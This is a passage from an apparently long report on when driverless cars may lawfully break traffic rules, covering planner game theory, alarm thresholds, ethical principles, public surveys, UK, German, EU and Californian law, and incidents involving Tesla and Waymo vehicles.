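| **Left car stays** | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |

Both cars swerving is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both staying. In a third equilibrium, each swerves with probability 1/3, so the left car hits the right one in two of every nine encounters. Total damage is lowest if both swerve, but the game doesn't determine which equilibrium the cars choose.

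Vicini and colleagues then let the deer stay, move into the right lane or leave the road, each with probability 1/3. When only the left car could see which way the deer went, there were again several equilibria. In two, the right car left the road and got −1, while the left car avoided all damage. In the other, both stayed in their lanes and each got −2/3 on average. The left car's information didn't help the right car, even though the right car knew the left car had it. The researchers concluded that the cars need to communicate explicitly.

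The calculation leaves out braking, which is usually the first thing to try, and compares only swerving and staying. Swerving has an expected payoff of −3 times the chance that the right car stays, and staying has a payoff of −2, so the left car should swerve only if the right car has more than a one in three chance of making room. If the left car can estimate that chance, it can choose the best action without solving a game.

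Solving the game is useful while each car can still influence the other. Suppose a human drives the right-hand car and needs a second to react. With three seconds remaining, the left-hand car can start to move over and see whether the driver makes room. With 0.8 seconds remaining, the driver can't react in time, so the planner only needs to predict where the right-hand car is already heading. If it is staying in its lane, the left-hand car should brake and stay in its own lane too. Two driverless cars that respond in 0.1 seconds could keep influencing each other for longer, particularly if they communicate.

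The same applies at the intersection. Two stopped cars deciding who goes first are playing a game because each driver can respond to the other. A truck driver who isn't looking can't respond to the car, so the planner has to predict whether the truck will stop and compare the risks of staying and moving.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

A planner can raise a false alarm or miss an emergency. In a false alarm, it breaks a rule unnecessarily, perhaps because a sensor reported a truck that wasn't there or because another driver was about to brake. In a missed emergency, it obeys the rule and the car has a crash that breaking the rule would have prevented. A more sensitive trigger reduces missed emergencies but causes more false alarms.

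Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, for a monitor that detects illegal driving. By law, a driver changing lane must not "impede" others and a driver turning must not "interfere" with traffic going straight, but the law gives no numbers. They looked for thresholds in recordings of Chinese traffic, counting a manoeuvre as a violation if it left too little room or made the other driver brake or steer noticeably.

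| Manoeuvre | Lawful cases flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lane in front of another car | 160 (24%) | 8 |
| Turning left across traffic | 9 (6%) | 42 |

For left turns, the chosen threshold was a gap of 3.4 seconds between the two cars. The monitor took about 1.3 milliseconds per check in a field test, which is fast enough. The counts concern illegal driving, not emergencies, but they show that it is hard to set a threshold when drivers differ, since some braked for a turning car that was far away and others didn't brake for one that was close.

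The recordings also suggest that an RSS distance would make a poor emergency trigger on its own. In most of the 767 lane changes that Yu and colleagues analysed, the car behind was closer than the RSS distance, yet only 33 of those cars clearly had to brake or steer away. A planner that broke a rule whenever the gap was that short would break rules very often.

Emergencies are rare, so even a trigger that seems accurate can cause mostly unnecessary violations. Suppose that one in 10,000 intersection crossings requires the car to break a rule, and that the trigger detects 99 percent of these cases and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the others. In a million crossings, the car would break a rule correctly 99 times and unnecessarily about 1,000 times, so about ten of every eleven violations would be mistakes.

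The planner could wait for the alarm to persist. If each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be one in a million. At ten checks a second, waiting for two more checks would take 0.2 of the 0.25 seconds available in the dry-road example. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a reflection that looks like a truck in one reading may look like one in the next.

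It makes more sense to set a different threshold for each violation. Let *F* be the harm from an unnecessary violation and *M* the harm from missing an emergency. The planner should break the rule when the probability of an emergency is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). Suppose *M* is 100. If *F* is 0.1 for giving up a turn, the planner should yield when the probability is above 0.1 percent. If *F* is 10 for running a red light, because someone may be crossing, the probability has to be above 9 percent. The planner can therefore give up a turn on much weaker evidence than it needs to take a turn or cross on red.

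Recent field tests have measured violations more than the reasons for them. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored 20 driverless systems in a Chinese competition where real cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crosswalks, and 17 crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

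The 15 test scenes used simulated vehicles to provoke violations, so some cars may have crossed a line to avoid hitting one of those vehicles. The published violation rates don't separate violations that prevented a crash from those that didn't. Jian and colleagues write that future systems need more flexible ways to apply the rules when breaking them temporarily may be justified. To measure both unnecessary violations and failures to break a rule when necessary, researchers could run each scene twice, once with a truck that brakes late and once with a truck that never brakes, and record whether the car breaks the rule only in the second run.

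## Arguments for and against letting the vehicle break a rule

A planner that detects an emergency can respond by breaking a traffic rule only if engineers have allowed the car to do so. The moral case for allowing this starts from the purpose of traffic rules. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by an expert group for the European Commission, describes those rules as "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves".

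A solid centre line exists mainly to prevent head-on crashes. If a pedestrian steps out and the oncoming lane is empty, the line protects nobody at that moment, and a car that stays in its lane may hit the pedestrian.

Human drivers already have some freedom to depart from the rules. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that traffic laws use terms such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration", which leave room for a driver's judgement, and that the police often let minor breaches go. A driverless car without that freedom could be more dangerous than a human driver in the same situation. The expert group wants no new model to be more dangerous to any category of road user than conventional driving is. A car that never left its lane could fail that test for pedestrians, unless it prevented enough other crashes to make up for the ones it couldn't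 avoid.

The expert group lists three responses when a rule conflicts with safety. Lawmakers can change the rule, the car can hand control to a person who decides whether to break it, or the car can break it and provide an explanation afterwards. In the third case, the courts judge whether safety justified the violation. The group doesn't accept comfort or efficiency as a justification.

Only the last of these is much use in the seconds before a crash, because lawmakers can't foresee every emergency and people need time to take over. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to react to a sudden failure just before a curve, and none of them kept the car on the road. The group didn't assume that software could make the decision well, so it asked researchers to study how far a machine can weigh one legal or ethical norm against another.

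### Duties to each road user

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out when a car may break a rule. Their paper, in the University of Michigan's Journal of Law and Mobility, has four principles:

- Principle 0: The car keeps a strict duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
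- Principle 1: The car may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful action would avoid it, obeying the rule would cause greater harm, and the violation breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Principle 2A: Otherwise, the car obeys every explicit rule.
- Principle 2B: Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

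Principle 2B covers a double-parked van, for example, where the law lets drivers cross the centre line to pass an "obstruction" without defining one.

These principles rest on duties rather than on the best overall outcome. Suppose a car can brake in its lane and kill a pedestrian who has stepped out, or swerve and slightly injure two people in an oncoming car. A car designed to minimise total harm would swerve, but one following Principle 0 would brake, because it has a duty not to hit the people in the oncoming car, who had no part in the conflict.

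D'Amato and colleagues see driving as a social contract, in which a driver who meets their legal duties has also done what ethics requires. They cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued that it is wrong to violate one person's rights to produce a better result overall. They also object to minimising harm on practical grounds. No planner can reliably predict the outcome of a collision several seconds away, and a car that tried to minimise harm might steer towards a cyclist wearing a helmet because that cyclist is more likely to survive.

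A planner applies the principles by drawing two safety boundaries around the car. The outer one marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the inner one marks a collision, with a small allowance for sensor error. If another road user crosses only the outer boundary, the car must restore the distance lawfully. If the planner predicts that someone will cross the inner one, it first looks for a lawful escape that keeps the proper distance from everyone. If there is none, it looks for a lawful escape that comes too close only to the person already in danger. It may consider breaking a rule only if both searches fail, and the plan must end with the car obeying the rules again or stopped somewhere safe. If nothing avoids the crash, the car brakes and steers as hard as it can to make it less severe, without endangering anyone new.

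Principle 1 is unclear about collisions that can't be avoided. It allows a violation that makes a collision less severe without preventing it, but D'Amato and colleagues define harm as any collision, however severe. If a car at a red light can't escape a truck but can halve the speed of the impact by pulling away, both choices end in a collision. By that definition neither causes greater harm, so the condition for running the light isn't met. Yet the last step of the planner's search suggests that the car should move anyway. Counting severity for the people already involved would remove the conflict without letting the car trade one person's safety for another's.

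A strict duty sometimes forbids the less harmful choice. D'Amato and colleagues accept this and reply that their approach limits a crash to those already involved. That is a good answer when the planner's injury estimates are guesses, but a much less satisfying one when swerving would almost certainly save the pedestrian's life and only break the oncoming car's wing mirror.

### Speeding and mounting the pavement

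Exceptions for particular rules are harder to agree on. The 2021 paper by Reed and colleagues examines speeding and mounting the pavement, using published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales. The 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces, charities and private individuals. They chose to take part, so their views may not match the wider public's.

Some respondents would never let a driverless car speed. They argued that a manoeuvre that needs extra speed should be abandoned or never begun, and that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the real limit. Some saw existing tolerances as a leftover from inaccurate speedometers, and thought a car that measures its speed precisely doesn't need them.

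Others would allow brief speeding to finish overtaking before meeting an oncoming car or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. One proposal would cap the time above the limit at five or ten seconds. Nobody wanted driverless cars to go much faster than the limit.

Most respondents would let a car mount the pavement to avoid a collision, but only as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Opponents worried about pedestrians who couldn't get out of the way, especially children and people with disabilities. Many respondents also objected to mounting a kerb at speed, which could burst a tyre or send the car out of control.

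Reed and colleagues argue that new traffic rules for driverless cars wouldn't settle these disagreements. No list of rules can cover every combination of weather, road and traffic, and an exception for emergencies would still leave the car to work out whether it is in one. They also don't think a car could learn from examples when to break a rule, because crashes are rare and a system trained this way can't give the ethical reasons for what it did.

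Some researchers propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what society considers good and bad driving. Legislators would set it after public consultation, governments could choose different versions, and regulators would revise it as evidence came in. Manufacturers could still make a car feel sporty or comfortable within the function's limits. The researchers oppose letting passengers choose the ethical settings, because a passenger who put their own safety first might cause a pedestrian's death.

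The paper doesn't work through a function, but a simple example shows what legislators would have to decide. Suppose the function totals the expected serious injuries and adds a penalty of 0.001 injuries for mounting the pavement. The car would then mount the pavement whenever doing so cut the chance of one serious injury by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the penalty were 0.1, the cut would have to exceed 10 percentage points. Reed and colleagues want the function to account for more than consequences, including who is acting and what kind of action it is, so legislators would have to agree on more numbers.

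D'Amato and colleagues think none of this is necessary, since existing law on human harm is enough to guide a planner. Their approach looks more practical for imminent collisions, because it doesn't require an agreed value for every outcome and an engineer can build it now. But it still depends on what distance satisfies the duty of care, which the law doesn't specify. Public bodies could set that distance without writing a function for the whole of driving.

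### Objections and replies

Predictability is an argument for treating red lights as a hard rule, and it is also an argument against other exceptions. Reed and colleagues cite research in which other vehicles rear-ended automated vehicles 4.8 times as often as they rear-ended human-driven ones. The likely reasons include where and when the automated vehicles stopped at intersections.

That figure is evidence that predictability matters, but not that cars should always obey the rules. A car can surprise the driver behind by stopping lawfully where most people would keep going, and many drivers who see a child in the road expect the car ahead to swerve. The objection is much stronger when the car would have to mount the pavement, because people there have little reason to watch for cars.

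A whole fleet can also make the same bad decision. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, warn that all vehicles with the same hardware or software share the same faults. A person who mistakes a plastic bag for a child makes one bad swerve, but if 10,000 cars share that mistake and each meets such a bag once every 100 days, the fleet makes 100 bad swerves a day until someone fixes the software.

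But a strict rule's failures would also repeat across the fleet, because every car would stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. One update can also correct all 10,000 cars, which is impossible with 10,000 human drivers. The objection therefore supports introducing an exception in a few cars first and withdrawing it quickly if it goes wrong.

Consent is a more difficult problem, because people on the pavement or in the oncoming lane, unlike the passengers, don't choose to share the road with a driverless car. Many drivers say they would accept some of the danger themselves. The AA's *Who lives, who dies?* (2019) reports a poll of more than 21,000 drivers in which 59 percent said that, in an unavoidable crash, the car should put them at risk as its passenger if the alternatives risked more lives.

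Principle 0 is the best reply, since it stops the car from avoiding one crash by endangering someone new. Obeying the rule can also harm someone who never consented, such as a cyclist who falls in front of the car. But every manoeuvre carries some risk, so the duty of care can limit the danger to bystanders but not remove it. The expert group's test of harm to each category of road user would show whether a fleet was protecting its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

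Manufacturers would also be judging their own exceptions. They want journeys to be quick and have an interest in describing a violation as necessary. Participants in workshops run by Reed and colleagues cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reason for distrust, and one wanted society, not manufacturers, to set the legal framework. D'Amato and colleagues share part of this concern. They want a developer who thinks a rule reduces mobility without improving safety to raise the matter with regulators and keep obeying the rule in the meantime.

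In reply, supporters of exceptions can cite the expert group's condition that the car must be able to explain each violation to a court. That explanation is useful only if outsiders can check it against the car's records and against limits the manufacturer didn't choose, since a company that sets its own duty-of-care distance can make many violations look justified.

The last objection is that exceptions for emergencies will turn into exceptions for convenience. This could easily happen, since the proposals in the consultation ranged from avoiding a crash to letting an ambulance through to keeping traffic moving. Liu and colleagues' planner already allows exceptions for convenience, because its payoffs let a car take someone else's turn whenever the gap is big enough.

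Drift toward routine rule-breaking is easier to detect in driverless cars than in human drivers. Reed and colleagues note that these cars record their speed, location and braking, so even a small excess over the speed limit leaves a trace. An inspector could count the violations that occurred without a predicted collision and require that number to be close to zero. This check works only if the software treats an imminent collision as a condition for breaking the rule. If the software instead weighs danger against other factors, no single record shows whether the car broke the rule for safety or to save time.

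### Giving up a turn and crossing the centre line

These objections are weak when a car gives up its turn at an all-way stop. Yielding breaks no right-of-way rule, so the car doesn't need Principle 1. Even if the car made 1,000 unnecessary four-second yields for each crash it prevented, the delay would total only about 67 minutes per crash prevented.

A fault shared across a fleet would mostly cause delay, and other drivers might exploit it. The main danger is to the driver behind, who may not expect the car to stop again after setting off. The planner should therefore decide while the car is still stationary or barely moving.

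Crossing a centre line is different because a mistake can kill someone. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. The planner takes 0.2 seconds to respond, and the car can brake or steer at 7 metres per second squared. If it brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrian at about 5 metres per second. If it steers instead, it can finish moving 2 metres sideways just before it reaches the pedestrian, but then spends perhaps three seconds across the line.

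All four principles allow the car to cross if the road ahead is empty. If another car is approaching at the same speed, the two close at 28 metres per second, so the other car must be at least 84 metres away for them to miss each other if neither slows. If the duty of care requires a further second of separation, the distance must be at least 112 metres.

| Distance to oncoming car | Result of crossing | Decision with a one-second margin |
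|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Head-on collision unless someone brakes | Brake in lane |
| 100 m | Cars miss by 16 m | Brake in lane |
| 200 m | Cars miss by 116 m | Cross |

In the middle row, the margin protects the oncoming driver by keeping the car from crossing, but the car then hits the pedestrian. Crossing would have harmed nobody if the planner's predictions were right. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overcautious boundary can have this effect. With no margin, however, a small error in estimating the other car's speed or the time needed to return could cause a head-on crash. The disagreement over whether to allow the manoeuvre therefore becomes one about how much separation to require.

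The planner must also be able to see far enough. If a bend or the crest of a hill hides the road beyond 80 metres, the planner can't rule out that another car will be within 84 metres by the time the vehicle crosses. D'Amato and colleagues note that a court could consider it negligent to move into a hidden area. A human driver might take that risk to save a child, and many people would forgive the driver even if it went wrong. Programming thousands of cars in advance to take the same risk is harder to justify.

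### What the public accepts

Public opinion supports letting a self-driving vehicle break rules in emergencies, but not for convenience. In late 2022, Reed and colleagues surveyed people across the UK about a self-driving bus and analysed 1,502 responses. Respondents rated their agreement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Agreement that the bus should be allowed to break the rules to avoid a collision, such as by swerving across double white lines to miss a pedestrian, averaged 7.32. Agreement that it should not break them to avoid holding up traffic averaged 7.68. Most respondents came through Facebook, so the sample may not represent the country.

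Support was weaker when the action might hurt someone else. Emergency action to avoid a pedestrian scored 6.96 when it risked injuring passengers. Putting passengers ahead of other road users in an unavoidable collision scored 5.23, and opinions varied widely.

The same project held two workshops with a total of 15 people, who leaned towards always obeying the rules. Their discussion began with a late bus edging into traffic on the way to a theatre, which is a question about convenience, and this may explain why their view seems to contradict the survey. One participant who said the bus shouldn't break the law immediately thought of an exception, a traffic light stuck on red. Survey respondents and workshop participants differed more clearly over ambulances. Respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let one pass, while most participants in the workshop that discussed this didn't want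 the bus to enter a crossing on red.

People may judge a violation differently once they know how it ended. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, January 2026) reports three online experiments with 129, 152 and 171 people in the UK. Each person read nine illustrated stories about a vehicle that met a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out, or a delay, such as a slow cyclist. Some people read that an automated system was driving, and the others read that a professional driver was.

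In the first experiment, the vehicle crossed a broken centre line, which is legal in the UK when it is safe. In the second, it illegally crossed solid double lines, and in the third, it stayed in its lane. Participants then rated blame and trust from 0 to 10. The blame scores below combine ratings for automated and human drivers.

| What the vehicle did | Trust in automated system | Trust in human driver | Blame after bad outcome | Blame after good outcome or near miss |
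|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line | 5.17 | 7.29 | 3.92 | 2.15 |
| Crossed solid lines | 3.94 | 6.17 | 5.49 | 2.90 |
| Stayed in lane | 5.60 | 7.40 | 3.54 | 1.52 |

Participants blamed the automated system more than the human for crossing solid lines (4.54 versus 3.86). They also blamed it more for staying in its lane, so they weren't simply asking machines to follow the rules. With broken lines, they blamed it more only in urgent situations.

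The outcome affected blame far more than whether a human or a machine was driving. When the vehicle crossed solid lines, a collision added 2.59 points of blame compared with a near miss, nearly four times the gap between machine and human. Yet the outcome depended on things outside the driver's control, such as whether a car reversing out of a driveway was in the way.

Blame was lowest when the vehicle stayed in its lane, which might tempt a manufacturer to choose inaction even when crossing would save more people. But the comparison is shaky because the experiments used different participants, and some of the bad outcomes in the third experiment were only traffic jams, while those in the other two were collisions with minor injuries. Zhang and colleagues also measured each attitude with a single question about a written story, which may not capture how people would react to a real crash.

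After reading stories about automated vehicles crossing solid lines, participants' average willingness to use one fell from 3.76 to 3.24, though the fall was significant only among those whose stories ended in collisions. Willingness also fell when a vehicle stayed in its lane and the outcome was bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people see automated vehicles as all alike, so they blame the whole fleet for one car's mistake. That reaction is partly reasonable when the cars share software.

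They recommend stricter conditions for illegal manoeuvres than for legal ones, and agreed criteria for judging a car's decisions. Without such criteria, a manufacturer could be pressured to change its planner after a well-publicised crash, even if crossing the line had been the right decision given the evidence the car had.

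## What the law requires when safety and a traffic rule conflict

A human driver who breaks a traffic rule to avoid a crash rarely has to justify it, because prosecutors seldom bring such cases. If a case reaches court, the driver may be able to rely on necessity, duress of circumstances or sudden emergency. Courts developed these doctrines for people under pressure, so they don't apply easily to a company that decided years earlier what its cars would do.

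### How courts treat a human driver

The defence of necessity justifies breaking a rule when obeying it would do more harm. English judges have mostly resisted it. In *Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), Lord Denning imagined a fire engine at a red light with the road clear and a man trapped in a burning house 200 yards ahead. He thought a driver who went through the light would commit an offence but should be congratulated rather than prosecuted. Regulations now let fire engines pass a red light if they don't endanger anyone or force another driver to brake or swerve. This resembles the narrow red-light exception suggested earlier for driverless cars.

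In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, linked this reluctance to a fear that defendants would claim to have chosen the lesser evil. Parliament has written some narrow exceptions instead. Section 34(4) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 protects drivers who can prove they drove on a pavement to save life or meet a similar emergency. But section 72 of the Highways Act 1835 also bans driving on a pavement and has no such exception, so these drivers depend on prosecutors not to use it.

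Duress of circumstances excuses a driver who acts under a threat of death or serious injury, so it wouldn't cover breaking a rule only to avoid damage to the car. In *R v Willer* (1986), a man drove onto a pavement to escape a gang of youths, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for reckless driving. Under the usual test, from *R v Martin* (1989), the driver must have reasonably believed that the threat existed, and a sober person of reasonable firmness must have been likely to respond in the same way.

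In civil negligence cases, the sudden emergency doctrine lowers the standard of care for someone who had no time to think. In *Parkinson v Liverpool Corporation* (1950), a bus driver braked hard for a dog and a passenger fell, but the court found no negligence. The emergency has to be unexpected. In *Caristo v Sanzone* (2001), New York's highest court held that a driver who slid down an icy hill couldn't rely on the doctrine because he knew about the freezing weather.

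In many American states, breaking a traffic law counts as negligence in itself (negligence per se). *My Car Broke the Law*, a post on the Michigan Technology Law Review's website, argues that a manufacturer would probably be liable on this basis if its car exceeded the speed limit by one mile per hour to enter the only safe gap on a motorway. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because American courts excuse some violations. In *Tedla v Ellman* (1939), New York's highest court held that two people who walked on the wrong side of a highway to avoid much heavier traffic on the lawful side were not automatically negligent. A manufacturer could make the same argument if its car crossed a line because staying in lane was more dangerous.

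### A decision made in advance

Duress of circumstances is the defence that fits software worst. It excuses people because fear can overpower an ordinary person's will. A planner doesn't feel fear, and the engineers who wrote it were not in danger at the time. A court could ask what a reasonable person in the car would have done, but that would test whether the action was reasonable without explaining why the company should be excused.

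The sudden emergency doctrine has a similar problem. A planner may have only a fifth of a second to respond, but its manufacturer had years to think about pedestrians stepping out and trucks failing to brake. A court that followed the reasoning in *Caristo* could decide that such events were foreseeable and hold the manufacturer to the ordinary standard of care. The manufacturer could fairly reply that it foresaw the general type of emergency but not the position of every car in this one, but that doesn't excuse having no plan for that type of emergency.

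The necessity defence fits better because it concerns the choice itself, regardless of what the decision-maker felt. Planning ahead may strengthen the defence, since a company can publish its exception to the traffic rule, test it and ask a regulator to approve it. But the defence is weakest in England, and judges who worry about one driver inventing an excuse may worry more about a company applying the same excuse across a fleet.

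All three doctrines also assume a human defendant. When no one is driving, the law first has to establish who is legally responsible for the violation. The summary of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's 2018 consultation, *Automated Vehicles*, proposed that the company behind the driving system should face regulatory sanctions, including improvement notices, fines and withdrawal of approval, if the vehicle did something that would have been an offence by a human driver.

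### Britain's three questions

In 2018, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether a driverless vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. Their example for the first question was a child who runs into the road too late for the car to avoid by braking alone, beside a pavement that looks empty. They wrote that a human driver's first priority is to avoid the child, and that failing to swerve could itself amount to careless or dangerous driving. A car that is blameless under the Blame-Free rules because it had the right of way might therefore still be at fault in a British court.

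Some developers disagreed, arguing that a car meets its duty by braking in its lane. One compared it to a tram, which nobody expects to leave the rails. The commissions answered that a United Nations resolution calls for automated vehicles to tolerate other people's errors, so following the rules might not be enough.

The insurance rules may favour staying on course over swerving. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the commissions explained, a person whose own fault caused the collision would be unlikely to receive compensation. A bystander on the pavement injured by the swerve could receive it. An insurer might therefore pay less when the car hits a careless pedestrian than when it swerves and injures someone else, even if swerving was the safer choice overall.

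The commissions described an American experiment suggesting that even speed limits are hard to put into code. Researchers gave 52 programmers the same record of just over an hour's driving and asked them to count the speeding violations. The programs found between 0 and 932 violations, mainly because they differed in how much tolerance they allowed and where they separated one offence from the next. British police guidance also allows some tolerance. It says a fixed penalty is normally appropriate only above the limit plus 10 percent plus 2 miles per hour, which is 35 in a 30 zone.

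*Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), by the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart, gives figures for the divided responses described earlier. Of the respondents, 52 percent accepted mounting the pavement to avoid an accident, and 56 percent accepted it to let an emergency vehicle pass. Most rejected edging through pedestrians, though a few thought, like Fox and colleagues, that driverless vehicles need to pose some small threat to make progress. The pavement figures are close enough to half that a slightly different group of respondents could have reversed the majorities.

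### Where British law stands in 2026

In January 2022, the two commissions recommended that the government publish a safety standard for driverless vehicles. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Under section 1, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a human driver. A vehicle travels legally under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so it can qualify even if it might sometimes break a rule. The Act does not list the emergencies in which breaking a rule is acceptable.

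The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out the government's ten draft safety principles. Principle 1 requires vehicles to obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits and road markings. Principle 3 requires "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm", and principle 6 requires the vehicle to minimise potential harm when a safety risk occurs.

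The draft doesn't rank these principles. If a child runs into the road and the oncoming lane is empty, principle 1 favours staying in lane, while principles 3 and 6 favour crossing the line. As with unranked rules in a rulebook, someone has to decide which principle takes priority. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would make that choice when deciding whether to authorise the vehicle.

The proposed standard, a "careful and competent" human driver, somewhat supports crossing, because a careful person would probably try to avoid the child. But under principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should use people who "follow traffic rules", so a manufacturer might exclude from its comparison data drivers who broke a rule to prevent a crash. The final version could avoid both problems by adding a short exception to principle 1.

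The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. According to the summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) wrote in June that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 Act. British courts have therefore had little chance to test these rules on a driverless car in ordinary service.

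### Germany: stop and ask

A German law that came into force in July 2021 requires a vehicle to put itself into a "minimal risk state" if it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021).

Under the Bundestag bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who oversees it remotely, and sends the data needed to judge the situation. The supervisor can then approve the manoeuvre. If the supervisor orders a different manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must reject the order and return to the minimal risk state.

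Asking a supervisor for permission works well when the obstacle is a double-parked van. The car stops behind the van, proposes crossing the centre line, and waits for approval. This process can't work when a truck is three seconds away, because the supervisor would have to receive the data, understand the scene and answer before the car could move.

A parliamentary committee made the rule harder to apply in that case. The government's bill defined the minimal risk state by its purpose, the greatest possible safety for others given the traffic. The committee's recommendation to the Bundestag (*Beschlussempfehlung*) redefined it as coming to a standstill in the safest possible place. A car at a stop line with a truck behind it is already at a standstill, so the manufacturer would have to argue that the stop line was not the safest possible place and that the car was entitled to move to a better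 one.

A separate requirement for an accident-avoidance system may help when safety and a traffic rule conflict. The system must avoid and reduce damage, give human life the highest priority, and never choose between people by age, sex or other personal characteristics. The law doesn't expressly allow the system to break a traffic rule, but the bill seems to account for sudden manoeuvres, because it requires the vehicle's keeper to store data whenever the vehicle swerves or makes an unplanned lane change.

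General German law also supports an exception. Section 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, which covers most traffic violations, justifies an act that averts a present danger if there is no other way to avert it and the protected interest substantially outweighs the harmed one. Saving a life would easily outweigh crossing an empty lane. German law is probably best read as requiring a driverless car to stop and ask when a rule blocks its journey, but allowing it to break the rule when a collision is imminent. A court would still have to decide whether a defence written for people also applies to a machine.

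A car's keeper might have to pay for damage even if breaking the rule was justified. A 2026 research paper from the Bundestag describes the keeper's liability as strict, meaning it doesn't depend on fault. If a car lawfully swerves to save a pedestrian and damages a parked car, the parked car's owner can still claim compensation from the keeper.

### UN and European rules

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, and counts any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. The original version, in force from 2021, allowed the car to steer around a danger but treated the lane marking as a hard rule, which the car could not break even in an emergency.

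EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, is less restrictive. Vehicles must obey the traffic rules of the country where they drive, and must also brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. Like the British draft, the regulation has no general rule for when these duties conflict. Vehicles may not put the lives of people inside ahead of the lives of people outside.

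A broader UN regulation for automated driving would require vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In June 2026, the Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Manufacturers would have to support their safety claims with structured arguments and evidence, which would be a natural place to describe an emergency exception and the tests supporting it.

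### California's notices and actual violations

California has focused on who receives the ticket. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and in effect since July 2026, lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit. The officer who issues a notice may not know what the car was trying to avoid, so the company's own records would matter.

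In the best-known American case, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in February 2022 because their test software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had allowed this only when the software detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby and every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The company knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but disabled it after meetings with the US safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

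Tesla's feature resembles Liu and colleagues' payoffs, which let a car go when it's another car's turn if the gap is comfortable. Both relax a rule because the road looks clear, even without an emergency. The recall suggests that American regulators won't accept a clear road as a reason to ignore a stop sign.

Waymo's cars broke a rule with a more obvious safety purpose when they passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 such incidents. Waymo recalled its software that December. A stopped bus can hide a child crossing in front of it, so a planner that considers only the people it has detected will underestimate the danger.

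In July 2026, NHTSA warned the entire self-driving industry about interference with firefighters and other first responders. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that the agency told operators to attend meetings by the end of the month and bring solutions. Emergency workers complained about cars that broke traffic laws or froze in active lanes, and thought Waymo's performance was getting worse. A car that stops whenever it is unsure can therefore put other people in danger.

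*A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, by Potter, describes another incident. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back freeway traffic while a crew cleared debris, and a Waymo car edged towards a gap beside them until a patrol car blocked it. Potter found no report of a citation.

None of these episodes involved breaking a rule to avoid a collision. Tesla chose to break a rule to save time, and the Waymo incidents look like failures to recognise or respect a special situation. The episodes are good evidence of how regulators treat unnecessary violations, but they offer little precedent for a manufacturer whose car breaks a rule in a real emergency.

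### How liability changes the care people take

Courts also influence driving before a crash, because the prospect of having to pay for one gives people a reason to be careful. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, modelled this as a game with three levels. A lawmaker first chooses the liability rule. The manufacturer then chooses how much to spend on safety, represented by the quality of the car's sensors. Human drivers respond by choosing how carefully to drive, and play a Nash game with each other.

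More care by either party reduces the chance of a crash. If one happens, the two parties divide the loss by comparing the care each took with a legal standard. Party *i*'s share is:

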